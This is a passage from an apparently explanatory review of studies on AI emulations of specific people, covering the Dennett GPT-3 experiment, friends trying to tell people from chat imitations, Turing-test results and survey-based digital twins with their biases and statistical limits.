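Schwitzgebel did not present the result as evidence that the model thought like Dennett. "We didn't create another Daniel Dennett", he told Vice. He also stressed that this was not a Turing test, in which a judge questions a hidden machine to decide whether it is human, because the experts saw only single answers and could not ask follow-up questions. He had no doubt that a longer conversation would soon have shown them they were not talking to Dennett. Strasser and colleagues had already found that they could easily expose the model by asking about its earlier replies, and they advised checking every output against the author's works. They thought such models were mainly of interest to people who already knew the author well.

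The test also favoured the model by asking for single paragraphs on familiar subjects. Dennett had written at length about most of these subjects, so the model could often combine things he had already said. It never had to defend a claim against an objection or keep a second answer consistent with its first, and its four conflicting answers about machine consciousness suggest that it would have struggled to do so. The test does show that a model from 2022 could sometimes write a paragraph on Dennett's usual subjects that experts took for his, even when nobody selected its best answers.

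Dennett told Vice that most of the model's answers were "pretty good", but a few were nonsense or plainly failed to grasp his arguments, and a few of the best contained statements he would "sign on to without further ado". His verdict is better evidence of fidelity than the experts' choices, because only he could say whether an answer matched his view. But he gave an overall impression, without a count of the answers in each group. He was also judging what he would endorse, and a person may endorse a sentence he would never have produced.

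The experiment did not make Dennett more comfortable with the technology. He called GPT-3 "a sort of automatic plagiarist" and wanted laws against some of its uses. According to Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he argued in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that governments should outlaw making "counterfeit people", AI systems that can pass for human beings. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* tentatively suggests, partly based on Dennett's memoir, that his experience with DigiDan contributed to this alarm.

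Some critics doubted that the model's success meant much. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Vice that a model trained on Dennett's writing would naturally produce text that sounds like him, and that the text meant nothing to the model. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, said that GPT-3 had statistics about language but no model of the world or of philosophical theories. He and his colleagues had asked it why someone would choose the front or back seat of a car. It missed the custom of sitting in the back of a taxi and in the front of a friend's car, and offered explanations such as the person's height. That example involves a model from 2020 and is weak evidence about current ones. Scheutz also worried that people who don't already know the answer to a question can't easily tell whether the model has made its answer up, a concern that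 is more relevant to current models. In the Dennett study, even people who knew the subject well were often wrong about which answer was his.

Other objections concerned Dennett himself. P.D. Magnus thought that Dennett's reply about robots did not answer the question, and wondered whether he would have written differently in an ordinary interview, not knowing that his words would appear beside a machine's. Schwitzgebel accepted that this might have influenced Dennett, but noted that people often sidestep questions in ordinary interviews too. If Dennett was trying to be distinctive, the experts had an easier task than they would with his everyday prose. His wit could also have misled readers who knew him from his books, where he had more room to explain himself. Stephan Schleim asked whether the result might show that Dennett was less original than people supposed, rather than that the model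 was good. Schwitzgebel replied that Dennett seemed to him as original as any philosopher. The test can't settle Schleim's question because it included no second philosopher for comparison. Fine-tuning the same model on a less distinctive writer would have helped.

### Later emulations of philosophers

GPT-3 is now several generations old, so the 51% doesn't show how well experts would do against a current model. Newer models would probably give fewer incoherent answers, and they can process far more of an author's work at once. Nobody seems to have used a similar blind comparison to test whether they would also do better where an author's late views differ from those in most of their books.

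People have kept building emulations of philosophers, mostly for teaching or public use. *LuFlot* (2024), on the Blog of the APA, describes a chatbot built on more than thirty years of writing by Luciano Floridi, the director of Yale's Digital Ethics Center. The chatbot cites the works it draws on, so a student can check whether Floridi said what it attributes to him. The citations don't show whether he would accept a conclusion the chatbot draws by combining several works.

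Nigel Warburton tried a chatbot of the ethicist Peter Singer and reported in The New European that its short, clear explanations of utilitarianism impressed him until the novelty wore off. It answered as Singer only some of the time. A clear explanation of utilitarianism could come from any good textbook, and this was one writer's informal trial.

Kelly Truelove's LucretiusGPT is trained on the Roman poet and philosopher Lucretius. According to Daily Nous' *AI As History of Philosophy Tool*, Truelove gave it modern thought experiments from a 2020 survey of philosophers. Its answers may suggest new readings of Lucretius to people who study him, but nobody can compare them with his own because he never faced these questions.

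Bhavya Sharma, a student of Schwitzgebel's, built an emulation of his teacher called e-Schwitz. Sharma argues that such systems must trade fidelity against novelty. At one extreme they only quote the author, and at the other they produce random or generic ideas. The trade-off holds for fidelity to what the author has already written, but not for fidelity to what the author would say next. Dennett's remark about having a baby departed from decades of his published work. If an emulation had predicted that remark, it would have been both novel and faithful. Researchers could test e-Schwitz this way, because Schwitzgebel can still answer the questions people ask it.

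## Friends trying to tell a person from an AI imitation

The experts who judged the Dennett model knew him mostly through his books, whereas friends know a person's typing habits, private jokes and unpublished memories from years of messages. Three teams have tested whether people can tell someone they know from a model imitating that person in chat. Their results look quite different from those of the ordinary Turing test, in which a model only has to pass as human.

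### Seeming human and seeming to be one person

Strangers now do badly at telling people from machines. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), each judge exchanged messages with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of games, and the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56%. Both models had instructions to behave like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. With instructions only to convince the judge that they were human, GPT-4.5 won 36% of games and Llama won 38%. In a later experiment with fifteen-minute chats, GPT-5 won 59% with the same character.

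A model in this test can pose as anyone. Jones and Bergen think judges can pick it over a real person because judges compare each partner with their own idea of how humans talk, and a model may fit that idea better than a human does. A friend instead compares the messages with how one particular person writes. Slang that makes a model seem human to a stranger would immediately give it away to a friend if the person it is imitating never uses slang.

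Strangers who share a background have a little of the advantage that friends have in telling a person from an AI. Judges picked Llama as the human in 65% of games against people recruited online, but in only 45% when the judge and the real person were both students at the University of California San Diego. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests that students could ask one another about shared experiences and details of the campus. The students still picked GPT-4.5 over their fellow students 69% of the time.

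### Twelve people and their acquaintances

For *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) built emulations of twelve people from their message histories and recruited 114 judges, nearly all of whom knew the person being emulated. A judge chatted for three minutes with either the person or an emulation, and then said which it was. The opening topics ranged from ones that needed little personal knowledge, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, to ones that needed a lot, such as a favourite holiday.

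The researchers gave three commercial models a chat excerpt of 15 to 38 messages to imitate. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, on the person's actual replies. Most versions also had a memory. A language model built it by summarising each past conversation, merging related summaries, and merging those again into broad themes, such as several years of quiz competitions. During a chat, software worked down from the themes to the events behind them and gave the emulation up to seven memories.

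| Chat partner | Judged to be the real person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 5% |
| o1, prompted, with memory | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 25% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 500 examples, with memory | 25% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples, with memory | 35% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on the full archive, no memory | 42% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on the full archive, with memory | 44% |
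| The real person | 71% |

The best emulation's 44% looks different beside the 71% for the real people, whom their own acquaintances took for machines in nearly three chats out of ten. If half the chats had been with the real person and half with the best emulation, these rates would give:

judges' accuracy = (71% + 56%) / 2 ≈ 63%

Random guessing would give 50%, so the judges could tell the two apart, but not well.

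In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones report that people who chatted with an unknown human correctly called them human 71% of the time, about as often as Shi and colleagues' judges accepted the real person. Knowing the partner does not seem to have made those judges more likely to accept a real one, perhaps because they had good reason to be suspicious. Only 285 of their 1,018 chats were with the real person, and after every chat they learned whether it had been.

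More training text clearly helped. Memory raised the best model's overall rate by only two points, well within the margin of error, but it may have helped more on personal topics. Judges rated how sure they were that they had met a human on a seven-point scale. On personal topics, the average rating rose from 3.50 without memory to 4.17 with it, compared with 5.05 for the real people. On general topics, it fell from 3.48 to 3.19, a difference that could be due to chance. Shi and colleagues noticed that models with memory sometimes forced remembered details into chats where they didn't belong.

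Frequent texting with the target significantly predicted how well people could tell the target from the imitation, but closeness to the target did not. Friends and siblings who seldom texted the target had trouble. Knowing someone in person for years apparently helps little without knowing how they write.

The results in the table partly reflect whether a model sounds human at all. The prompted models, especially GPT-4o and o1, wrote polished, overenthusiastic replies that would have looked artificial coming from anyone. Judges also chose only between their friend and a machine, never between their friend and another person, so an emulation could have passed by sounding human and roughly the right age. With twelve targets, this is the broadest of the three studies, but most participants were computer science students in their early twenties, whose casual messages may resemble one another.

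### Style from training, opinions from the archive

Guo and colleagues, who worked with one volunteer's ten-year archive, had seven friends and five strangers judge the same replies to 60 questions, half small talk and half about opinions. For each question, the judges ranked the volunteer's own answer among answers from five emulations. The friends had known the volunteer for at least three years, and the strangers had a short profile of the volunteer's work, education and background.

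Strangers significantly preferred the answers of the small Qwen model, which had a memory of the archive but no fine-tuning, to the volunteer's own. Friends preferred the real answers and put that model in the weakest group. Guo and colleagues report a probability of 0.006 that chance alone would produce such a strong preference for the real answers over the best emulation's. But their test treats every comparison as independent when the same seven people made all of them, so it understates the uncertainty.

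The differences between the emulations are clear in their answers to whether big or small cities are more appealing. The volunteer chose big cities, for the people one meets there. The fine-tuned model answered, "Ah, that's a tough one. Both have their own appeal!", which sounds like normal chat but gives no opinion. The model with memory alone leaned towards big cities, but added that it sometimes wanted the quiet of a small town. The model with both memory and fine-tuning replied bluntly that small cities were too slow. Friends ranked this answer highest of the five emulations' answers.

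Across all 60 questions, fine-tuning helped most with small talk, while retrieval and memory helped most with opinions. This is because nearly every message shows its author's style, but only a few contain a given opinion.

Guo and colleagues also cite word overlap in support of this division, but it is weaker evidence than the friends' rankings. The emulations without fine-tuning reproduced a larger share of the words in the volunteer's real answers (29% with retrieval and 36% with memory) than fine-tuning alone did (21%), which Guo and colleagues take as a sign of better content. But the combined emulations, which could draw on the same archive, reproduced only 16% to 17%. Length may explain the difference, since longer answers contain more words that might match, and the examples suggest that the models without fine-tuning wrote more. The higher ratings that memory earned on personal topics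 in *IMPersona* fit the friends' rankings, although those topics concerned events in people's lives more than their opinions.

Guo and colleagues' judges ranked single answers, which is less like real life than chatting, but this may matter less than one would expect. When Rathi and colleagues had people read transcripts of other people's Turing tests, the readers were right 60% of the time and the original judges 64%, which was not a significant difference. But those readers saw whole conversations. Guo and colleagues' judges saw one reply at a time, so an emulation would not have ranked lower for contradicting itself from one answer to the next.

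### A machine against human impersonators

Neither of these studies shows how well a person could do the same imitation. Wellyanto and colleagues' game provides that comparison. Judges were right in 17 of 30 all-human rounds. The rules forbade personal questions unrelated to the topic, and the topics were invented emergencies, such as getting a baby elephant down from the roof of a skyscraper, so judges couldn't ask about a shared holiday and had to rely mainly on manner.

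The second part of the study used the previously described emulation of its lead author. The prompt combined retrieved messages with an autobiography and notes on his writing habits. The messages came from an archive covering 2013 to 2024. He had written 39% of them, and the other 2,949 people in the archive had not explicitly agreed to this use. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the replies without fine-tuning. Software delayed them so that each took about 25 seconds, close to the human median of 26.

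Twenty of the author's friends then played in ten pairs, believing that all the players were human. In the first round, the emulation took the author's place while one friend in each pair pretended to be him, and the other friend had to say which of the two was the author. Seven of the ten judges chose the emulation. In the last round, each of the twenty friends had to choose between the emulation and the real author, and thirteen chose the author.

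The emulation appears to imitate the author better than his friends do, but less convincingly than he plays himself. There were too few rounds to establish either conclusion. To rule out guessing at the usual 5% significance threshold, the emulation would have needed to win nine of ten rounds against the friends, and the author fifteen of twenty against the emulation. If judges really could pick the author over the emulation 65% of the time, an experiment would need about 85 rounds for an 80% chance of detecting this.

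The order of the rounds adds to the uncertainty. Everyone had read the emulation's messages in the first round before encountering it again in the last, and half the judges had spent the first round imitating the author. That practice may have helped them recognise him. But in the last round the author was answering two chats at once, while a separate copy of the emulation handled each, which may have made his replies less typical of him. Wellyanto and colleagues therefore offer the ranking only as a hypothesis.

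A win against a human impersonator is also weaker evidence of fidelity than it may seem. The friend had to improvise, while the emulation could search a decade of the author's messages. In an all-human round between the other two, the author judged his own friends and was right in five games out of ten.

Interviews after the human games suggest that an emulation might fool someone's friends even if it got that person's opinions wrong. Most groups relied mainly on word choice, typing habits such as typos and emojis, and signs of how diligent or sociable the writer was. They rarely mentioned values or preferences.

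### What gave the imitations away

The author's friends recognised his style in the emulation's messages and often thought it overdone. One complained about too many emojis. Another noticed the greeting "Yo bruh" three times in the same format. A third said the author uses "let's gooooo" at the end of a conversation, but the emulation had used it far too early. The notes on his writing habits probably contributed to this, because a list of someone's favourite phrases doesn't show how rarely, or when, they use them.

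Other clues were that the emulation answered several points at once in a tidy summary, gave vague replies to direct questions, and let insults pass. One friend called it incompetent and was suspicious when it didn't respond, because the author "would've pushed back". This may be partly because the prompt told the model to stay on topic. The prompt also forbade repetition, but that had little effect.

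The emulation seldom invented facts, but it used the ones it had poorly. In one game the author mentioned New Orleans, where he and the judge had been to a bachelor party, and the judge recognised him by it. The emulation saw the same exchange but did not use it. In another chat the emulation brought up an Egyptian temple in a New York museum for no apparent reason, and the judge wondered whether the author had ever been to New York.

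When the researchers asked afterwards, six of the twenty friends said they had suspected that a player might be an AI. The other fourteen said they had not, including some who had correctly rejected the emulation but took it for a human other than the author. *IMPersona* could not have recorded that outcome, because its judges could choose only "human" or "AI".

Shi and colleagues' fine-tuned models had a different weakness. They abruptly changed the subject or their opinion. Real messages often respond to something that has just happened outside the chat, so a model trained on them learns to change topics for no apparent reason. Judges consistently exposed the emulations by asking about current events, such as the latest Super Bowl halftime show, or about where their partner was at that moment. Asking "Are you AI?" did not work. Web search would let a model answer questions about the halftime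 show, but not about the target's current location.

Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting AI Impostors*, had pupils at a summer camp play a chat game in which every player had an AI double, and the group tried to vote the doubles out. On the second day the researchers gave the doubles more information about the children, including their slang, and the doubles' messages became measurably more like the children's. The share of votes that correctly went to a double still rose from 79% to 87%, though the increase was only marginally significant. The children had learned by themselves to ask about things the doubles couldn't know, such as the colour of the wall, and messages that relied on such things rose from 3% of the total to 15%.

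The percentages somewhat overstate the children's skill. With three players and three doubles, a random vote among the other five would be right 60% of the time, and each child could easily spot the double that was claiming to be them. The change in tactics is more informative. It suggests that practice helps people more than better imitation of style helps the model, at least for a small model like the GPT-4o mini used here.

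All the emulations of friends and campers ran on models from 2024, so their success rates are weak evidence of what current models could do. Newer models probably write with less repetition, less forced enthusiasm and fewer abrupt changes of subject. Missing knowledge is harder to fix, because a friend can ask about a shared dinner that nobody wrote about. The friends in these studies had little time for such questions, since none of the chats lasted more than ten minutes. When the judges were strangers, tripling the length of the chat did not help them spot Llama. But friends have much more to ask about, and nobody has yet tested how convincing they find an emulation after talking to it for an hour.

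It also matters which friends judge the imitation. When Wellyanto and colleagues gave an early version only the author's WhatsApp messages, most of them to family, it was polite and reserved. When they gave it only his messages from the dating app Tinder, it was aggressively flirty. The final version mixed all six platforms, so it may have written in a manner that no single friend had seen. An emulation of Brouwer built to discuss research would need her work correspondence more than her messages to family, and colleagues who often write to her would judge it better than relatives who see her every week.

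## Digital twins built from survey answers

The friends in the chat studies mostly judged how a model wrote. Survey studies test only whether a model can predict a particular person's answers, and researchers can run that test for thousands of people at once. Much of this work uses Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that a team at Columbia University collected in early 2025.

### The people and the questions

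Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025, *Database Report*) recruited Americans through Prolific and balanced the sample by age, sex and ethnicity. Of the 2,509 people who completed the first wave of questions, 2,058 completed all four waves. They spent almost two and a half hours on the questionnaires in total and earned $37 each.

The first three waves contained 500 questions, of which 279 measured personality. The rest included 85 that tested reasoning and knowledge, 48 from classic experiments on biases in judgment, 40 that asked whether the person would buy a product at a given price, 34 on economic preferences such as attitudes to risk, and 14 on demographics. The record therefore covers someone's temperament in detail but includes little about their life history.

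The fourth wave repeated the 88 questions on biases and prices to measure how consistently people answer. Toubia and colleagues then gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini each person's other answers and had it predict those 88. Its accuracy, based on the size of the errors, was 71.7%. People matched their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy, and random answers scored 59.2%. The twins' accuracy was therefore a little over halfway between that of random answers and that of people repeating the questions. Toubia and colleagues also report a normalised accuracy of 88%, though random answers would get 72% on that measure.

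The experiments on biases are among the best known in psychology, so the model's training data probably included descriptions of them. Even so, the twins reproduced only about half of the effects. In one experiment on the sunk cost effect, in which money already spent sways people's decisions, the twins showed the opposite effect.

### Nineteen further studies

This first test didn't include twins built from demographic facts alone, so it couldn't show how much the other answers contributed. Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on less familiar questions in their mega-study, *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, published in Science Advances.

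The researchers invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 studies between April and June 2025, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. Topics included political donations, luxury goods, online privacy and hiring by algorithm. The researchers preregistered every study, recording their plan in advance, and named 164 outcomes to measure, such as a person's willingness to share a news article. Each twin then answered the same questions as its human counterpart, in the same experimental condition.

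Many of the studies used unpublished or new designs, and two experiments on default options show why this matters. People often stick with a preselected option, and a famous paper reported this effect for organ donation. When the organ donation experiment was run on the twins and the real participants, the twins showed a strong default effect but the participants showed none. With an unpublished design about green energy plans, the participants showed the effect and the twins did not. Peng and colleagues think the twins probably reproduced the famous result because it was in the model's training text.

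### What the personal record added

The main twins ran on GPT-4.1, with all of a person's earlier answers in the prompt. Peng and colleagues compared them with the same model given less information, and with random answers.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Across-person correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 74.8% | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| None | 73.4% | 0.080 |
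| None (random answers) | 62.9% | 0.001 |

Most of the accuracy came from the model's general knowledge of how people answer. The full record added 1.4 percentage points to that, and its lead of 0.2 points over demographic facts could easily be due to chance. The correlation improved more clearly, by about a third over demographics. (The model with no personal information scored above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, which changed its predictions.)

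A correlation of 0.197 is still low. Suppose we pick two people at random and ask which of them gave the higher answer. If predictions and answers follow a joint bell curve, the twins would get the order right with probability:

1/2 + arcsin(0.197)/π ≈ 56%

A coin would be right 50% of the time, and twins built from demographics about 55%.

An earlier preprint of the mega-study said that the twins' 75% accuracy "compares favorably" with the 82% people reach in matching their own earlier answers. But the 82% comes from the 88 older questions, and the published version omits the comparison. Without a retest on the new questions, we can't tell how much of the twins' error came from people's own inconsistency.

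Changing the model made little difference. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a DeepSeek model and a GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500, and none did significantly better than ordinary GPT-4.1. The highest correlation, 0.232, came from turning off the randomness in GPT-4.1's answers. A summary one-tenth as long as the full record worked about as well. Much stronger models have come out since, but the lack of progress from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 suggests the model was not the main limit.

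To test whether the information in participants' records limited the twins' performance, the team used XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. For each of 106 outcomes, they trained it on some participants' records and answers to the new question, then used it to predict everyone else's answers. XGBoost needed about 180 participants to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy. The twins had seen nobody's answers to the new question, so they provided in advance roughly the ranking that a researcher could otherwise get only by running the study on 180 people. A simpler statistical model might need fewer, since XGBoost can fit random noise when it has hundreds of inputs and few cases.

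XGBoost's correlation stayed below 0.29 even when it was trained on 650 participants. Either the 500 answers contain little information relevant to the new questions, or people's answers to those questions are hard to predict from anything. As an example of the first possibility, Twin-2K-500 did not ask about parents' schooling, and when one of the new studies did, almost all the twins answered that their father had only finished high school.

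### Which questions and which people

The twins tracked differences between people better on questions about personality, conflict, cooperation, thinking skills and technology. They did worse on political questions, on questions where one answer looks more respectable, and on judgments of whether something is good or bad. For instance, the twins' ratings of the creativity of ideas did not correlate significantly with the participants' ratings. These patterns are tentative, because only 12 of the 164 outcomes were political and only six measured personality.

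Digital twins can match people's views overall without matching those of the individuals they are modeled on. In a study of online advertising, twins and humans ranked practices in a similar order from least to most invasive. But how strongly a person felt that a practice violated their privacy had almost no correlation with their twin's response.

Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model's training text may represent such people better. Another, simpler possible explanation for the moderates is that people who usually answer near the middle of the scale are easier for any predictor to get nearly right, even one that knows nothing about them.

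### Twins from an existing panel

Companies and statistical agencies already hold years of survey answers collected for other purposes. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) tested whether such data are good enough to build digital twins, using the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has surveyed households since 1984. They gave three open-weight models, each small enough to run on a single graphics processor, up to 766 answers from each of 500 people and had the models predict 183 other answers.

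The results look far better than the mega-study's. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.590, which would put two random people in the right order about 70% of the time. In one setup, accuracy rose from about 65% with no personal information to 76% with all of it, a gain of almost 11 points, compared with 1.4 in the mega-study. The extra answers helped most on the questions the model got wrong without them.

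Kinzinger and Hartmann think the German panel reveals more about each person, but the choice of test questions may matter as much. They drew the 183 test questions at random from the same pool as most of the answers in the prompt. Although they removed near-duplicates, the prompt could still include answers closely related to a test question about someone's job or home. About two-thirds of the test questions concerned work, income, housing or migration, and only about 4% concerned attitudes, values or personality. A model can infer many other facts about someone's circumstances from answers showing that they are retired and own a house.

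*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses Twin-2K-500 to decide where a survey most needs human answers. It sets aside whole tasks for testing instead of single questions, on the grounds that questions within a task are so alike that dividing them between training and testing would make predictions look more accurate than they are. The mega-study's questions were even further from the training material, since they came from separate studies. Hanne Brouwer's colleagues would mostly want her emulation for proposals she has never discussed, so the mega-study is the better guide to how well it would do.

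In the German study, when the models were given the most information about a person, all three were more accurate with the raw questions and answers than with a written summary. One participant had chosen the lowest of six points, "does not apply at all", for a statement about getting annoyed when others take attention away from her. Her summary included only that she doesn't react annoyed, which leaves out how strongly she disagreed. The mega-study's summary kept numerical scores and percentile ranks, which may be why it lost so little. The German study also found that choosing the questions on which people differ most worked no better than choosing the same number at random.

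### How many human answers can twins replace?

Survey researchers usually want to estimate a population average or the effect of a treatment on the population, so even imperfect twins could reduce the number of people they need to survey. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) defines statistical substitutability as the extent to which twins' predictions reduce the human data needed for a valid estimate of a quantity chosen in advance.

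The method they build on, prediction-powered inference, surveys some people and uses twins to correct for the luck of the draw. For an average, one common version is:

estimate = H + λ(T − S)

H is the average answer of the people surveyed, S is the average prediction for those same people, and T is the average prediction for everyone who has a twin. If S is higher than T, the people surveyed probably give higher answers than average, so the correction lowers the estimate. The weight λ depends on how well the predictions track individual answers. If the predictions match the population average but don't capture differences between people, the best weight is zero and the twins don't improve the estimate.

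When there are many more twins than people surveyed, and λ has its best value, the number of human answers needed for a given precision falls by a fraction r², where r is the across-person correlation. At the mega-study's average correlation of 0.197, the reduction is about 4%, so a survey could use about 960 people instead of 1,000. At the German study's 0.590, it would be about 35%. These figures assume that researchers know the best value of λ, but in practice they must estimate it from the human answers they have.

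Wang and colleagues tested twins on 12 behavioural studies reconstructed from Twin-2K-500. They found that twins can reproduce average human effects even if they barely help predict who differs from the average. Twins that always predict too high could still reduce the number of human answers a study needs if they rank people correctly.

Many of those 12 studies had no obvious connection to the information in people's records, so Wang and colleagues added one with a clear connection. It examined how American partisans think the other party sees them, and the twins' records included each person's party. Newer models and richer records improved some measures but did not reliably reduce the amount of human data needed. Correcting the twins with human answers could make their averages more accurate, but small human samples often did not give a stable gain in precision. The added study was also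 limited because the Twin-2K-500 participants had never answered its questions, so the corrections came from a different group of people.

### The optimistic and the sceptical reading

The Columbia researchers judged their results more favourably in their earlier preprint than in the published version. The preprint presented the twins' promise and limits side by side, and stressed that the twins outperformed conventional machine learning that needed extra data. The published version calls their performance "underwhelming", warns against premature use, and devotes much of its length to five ways in which twins distort human behaviour. The average accuracy and correlation are the same in both, but the published version applies a stricter test of significance, which cuts the number of outcomes with a clearly positive correlation from 128 to 97.

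The case for optimism is that the twins had some success in predicting the results of studies that nobody had yet run. The correlation was above zero for 157 of the 164 outcomes, and it was higher with the personal record than with demographics. A company that can interview only 50 of its 2,000 customers might reasonably use even a weak ranking to decide whom to call first. Toubia and colleagues describe their early results as a lower bound on what twins could achieve, and the German study suggests that records more closely related to the question would help.

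Sceptics can reply that a small survey of humans would work as well. The twins' average answer was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the human average, and Peng and colleagues estimate that asking about ten randomly chosen people would get as close. It is also hard to predict when twins will be wrong. The team asked 68 people, mainly scholars and managers, to forecast the results of five experiments for humans and for twins. The real effect fell within the margin of error of their average forecast in all five experiments for humans, but in only two for twins.

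The optimistic reading is reasonable if the aim is to rank many people cheaply, but the sceptical reading is more convincing if a twin has to stand in for one person. The user then needs that person's actual answer, and 500 survey answers predicted it no better than 14 demographic facts did. Peng and colleagues suggest that twins may be more useful as well-informed advisers than as copies of people, but it isn't clear why a good adviser should be built from a particular person's answers.

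## Drift toward averages and stereotypes

Digital twins make systematic errors. When a model lacks the relevant information about someone, or has it but doesn't use it, it still has to answer, and it tends to fall back on something more general.

Suppose Hanne Brouwer's colleagues ask an emulation of her about the plan to pay outsiders to plant deceptive behaviour in models. The emulation may drift toward the item mean and give the answer most people would give. It may drift toward her demographic type and answer as a typical Dutch woman of 45 with a doctorate would. Or it may caricature her by exaggerating a few known traits, for example by starting from the best-known fact about her, that she dislikes benchmarks, and rejecting the plan because it sounds like one.

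### How researchers detect each failure

Researchers test for a pull toward the average by asking the same model the same questions without any information about the person. If the emulation agrees more with these generic answers than with the target's own, the personal material has had too little effect. The generic answers may differ from the human average, so careful researchers also compare the emulation with the average human answer to each question.

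The test for demographic type works the same way, except that the comparison model receives details such as the person's age, sex and education. Caricature needs a different test, because an exaggerated emulation may differ from the generic version even more than the real person does. Researchers instead check whether the target's strong and weak traits differ more in the emulation than in the real person, or whether simulated opinions follow party lines more closely than people's opinions do.

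All these tests need the target's real answers. Asking people whether a simulation seems realistic is a poor substitute, since participants in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) sometimes accepted familiar stereotypes while questioning unfamiliar ones. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a city's simulation shows all conservative residents preferring paper forms. Planners who found that plausible might cut back on digital outreach to them.

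Early work on these failures concerned groups. In *CoMPosT* (2023), Cheng, Piccardi and Yang called a simulation a caricature if it differed recognisably from the model's default output and exaggerated the traits in the prompt. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson warned in 2025 that models replacing human participants can misportray identity groups and make their members all sound alike. A prompt that contains only a demographic label gives a model little to work with. Digital twins seemed to offer a remedy, because a long record of one person should leave less room for stereotypes.

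### How much of a person the models miss

To measure how well that remedy works, Ahn and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini on the questions that people had answered twice, with each person's other survey answers in the prompt.

| Part of the deviation from the item mean | Share of variance | Recovered by the model | Recovered by the person's earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person signal (answering high or low in general) | 6.4% | 32% | 88% |
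| Person-by-item signal (stable views on particular questions) | 54.8% | 10% | 58% |
| Noise | 38.8% | – | – |

Nine-tenths of the stable 61% concerns particular questions. The model does best on the smallest part, a person's general tendency to agree with things. It predicts this tendency to some extent, but is much worse at predicting which things the person agrees with.

To calculate the recovered share, Ahn and colleagues split the predictions in the same way as the answers and compared the matching parts. For the person-by-item signal:

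share recovered = cov(h, m)² / (var(m) × S)

Here h is the question-specific part of people's later answers, m is the same part of the predictions, and S is the variance of the stable person-by-item signal. Noise in the later answers does not, on average, change the covariance between m and h, because the predictions were made without those answers and are unrelated to their noise.

People's own earlier answers are noisy too, so the 58% for those answers is not a limit. Given the shares of signal and noise, a single answer should recover about 54.8 / (54.8 + 37.5), or 59%, which is close to what Ahn and colleagues found. (The 37.5 leaves out a small part of the noise, a shift in people's general tendency.) The 58% shows that a large signal exists, but it isn't a realistic target for an emulation on new questions, where no earlier answer is available.

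The model's 10% is an average over very different questions. Ten asked people how much they supported certain policies, and ten more asked people to estimate how much of the public supported the same policies.

| Questions | Stable person-by-item signal | Recovered by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7 | 13.4 |
| Estimated public support for them | 33.9 | 1.5 |
| The other 29 questions | 49.7 | 0.4 |

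All figures are percentage points of the variance around the item means within that set of questions. The model recovered about a quarter of the signal on people's own policy views but less than a hundredth on the 29 other questions, although people's answers to those questions were nearly as distinctive.

The survey records included party and political ideology, which help a lot in predicting someone's policy views but little in predicting how they will respond to a puzzle or a price. Older data fit this explanation. Ahn and colleagues re-examined GPT-3's predictions for people in a 2016 American election survey. The predictions explained 21% of the differences between people in ideology and 19% in party identification, but 5% in political interest and 0.05% in patriotism.

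In the mega-study, however, twins did worse than usual on the few political outcomes. One of its studies asked respondents for their opinion of people who donate to both parties, and knowing a respondent's own party may not help much with that. Accuracy probably depends on whether the record contains something relevant to the specific answer.

Even when a language model is given a person's records, it may not use the information in them. Ahn and colleagues trained a ridge regression, a simple statistical model, on the same records and on other people's answers to each question. In the mega-study, the regression reached a de-meaned R² of 9.0%, compared with 4.4% for GPT-4.1. On the retested questions, it reached 15.4%, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4.1 mini. The regression had an advantage because it was trained on other people's answers, but its results show that the records contained usable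 information that the language models missed.

Much of what the models recovered came from demographics. Ahn and colleagues measured how much person-by-item variance GPT-4.1 recovered in the mega-study as its prompt included more information about the person. Out of an estimated 48 points, it recovered 0.2 with no personal information, 3.1 with demographics, and 4.3 with the full record. The estimate of 48 points assumes that answers in the mega-study were as stable as those in the retest, which nobody has checked.

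### The mega-study's five distortions

Peng and colleagues grouped the errors of their twins under five headings:

- Insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins stayed too close to the base model. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes.
- Stereotyping, meaning that the twins relied too much on demographics. Answers from twins with a full record were closer to those from demographics-only twins than to the real people's.
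- Representation bias, meaning that the twins were more accurate for some groups than for others.
- Ideological biases. The twins thought better of other people than the participants did, were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, and objected less to algorithms in hiring. Yet they marked down creative ideas that came from humans.
- Hyper-rationality. The twins tended to know the correct answer to factual questions. They also failed to show the attraction and compromise effects, in which adding another option to a menu changes which of the original ones people choose.

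The evidence for stereotyping and weak individuation is less direct than it looks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full-record twins differed on average by 0.132 from demographics-only twins, by 0.175 from the generic model, and by 0.252 from people. But two versions of one model share its tendencies, and human answers contain noise that no twin could match, so even a fairly good twin might be closer to the generic model than to a person.

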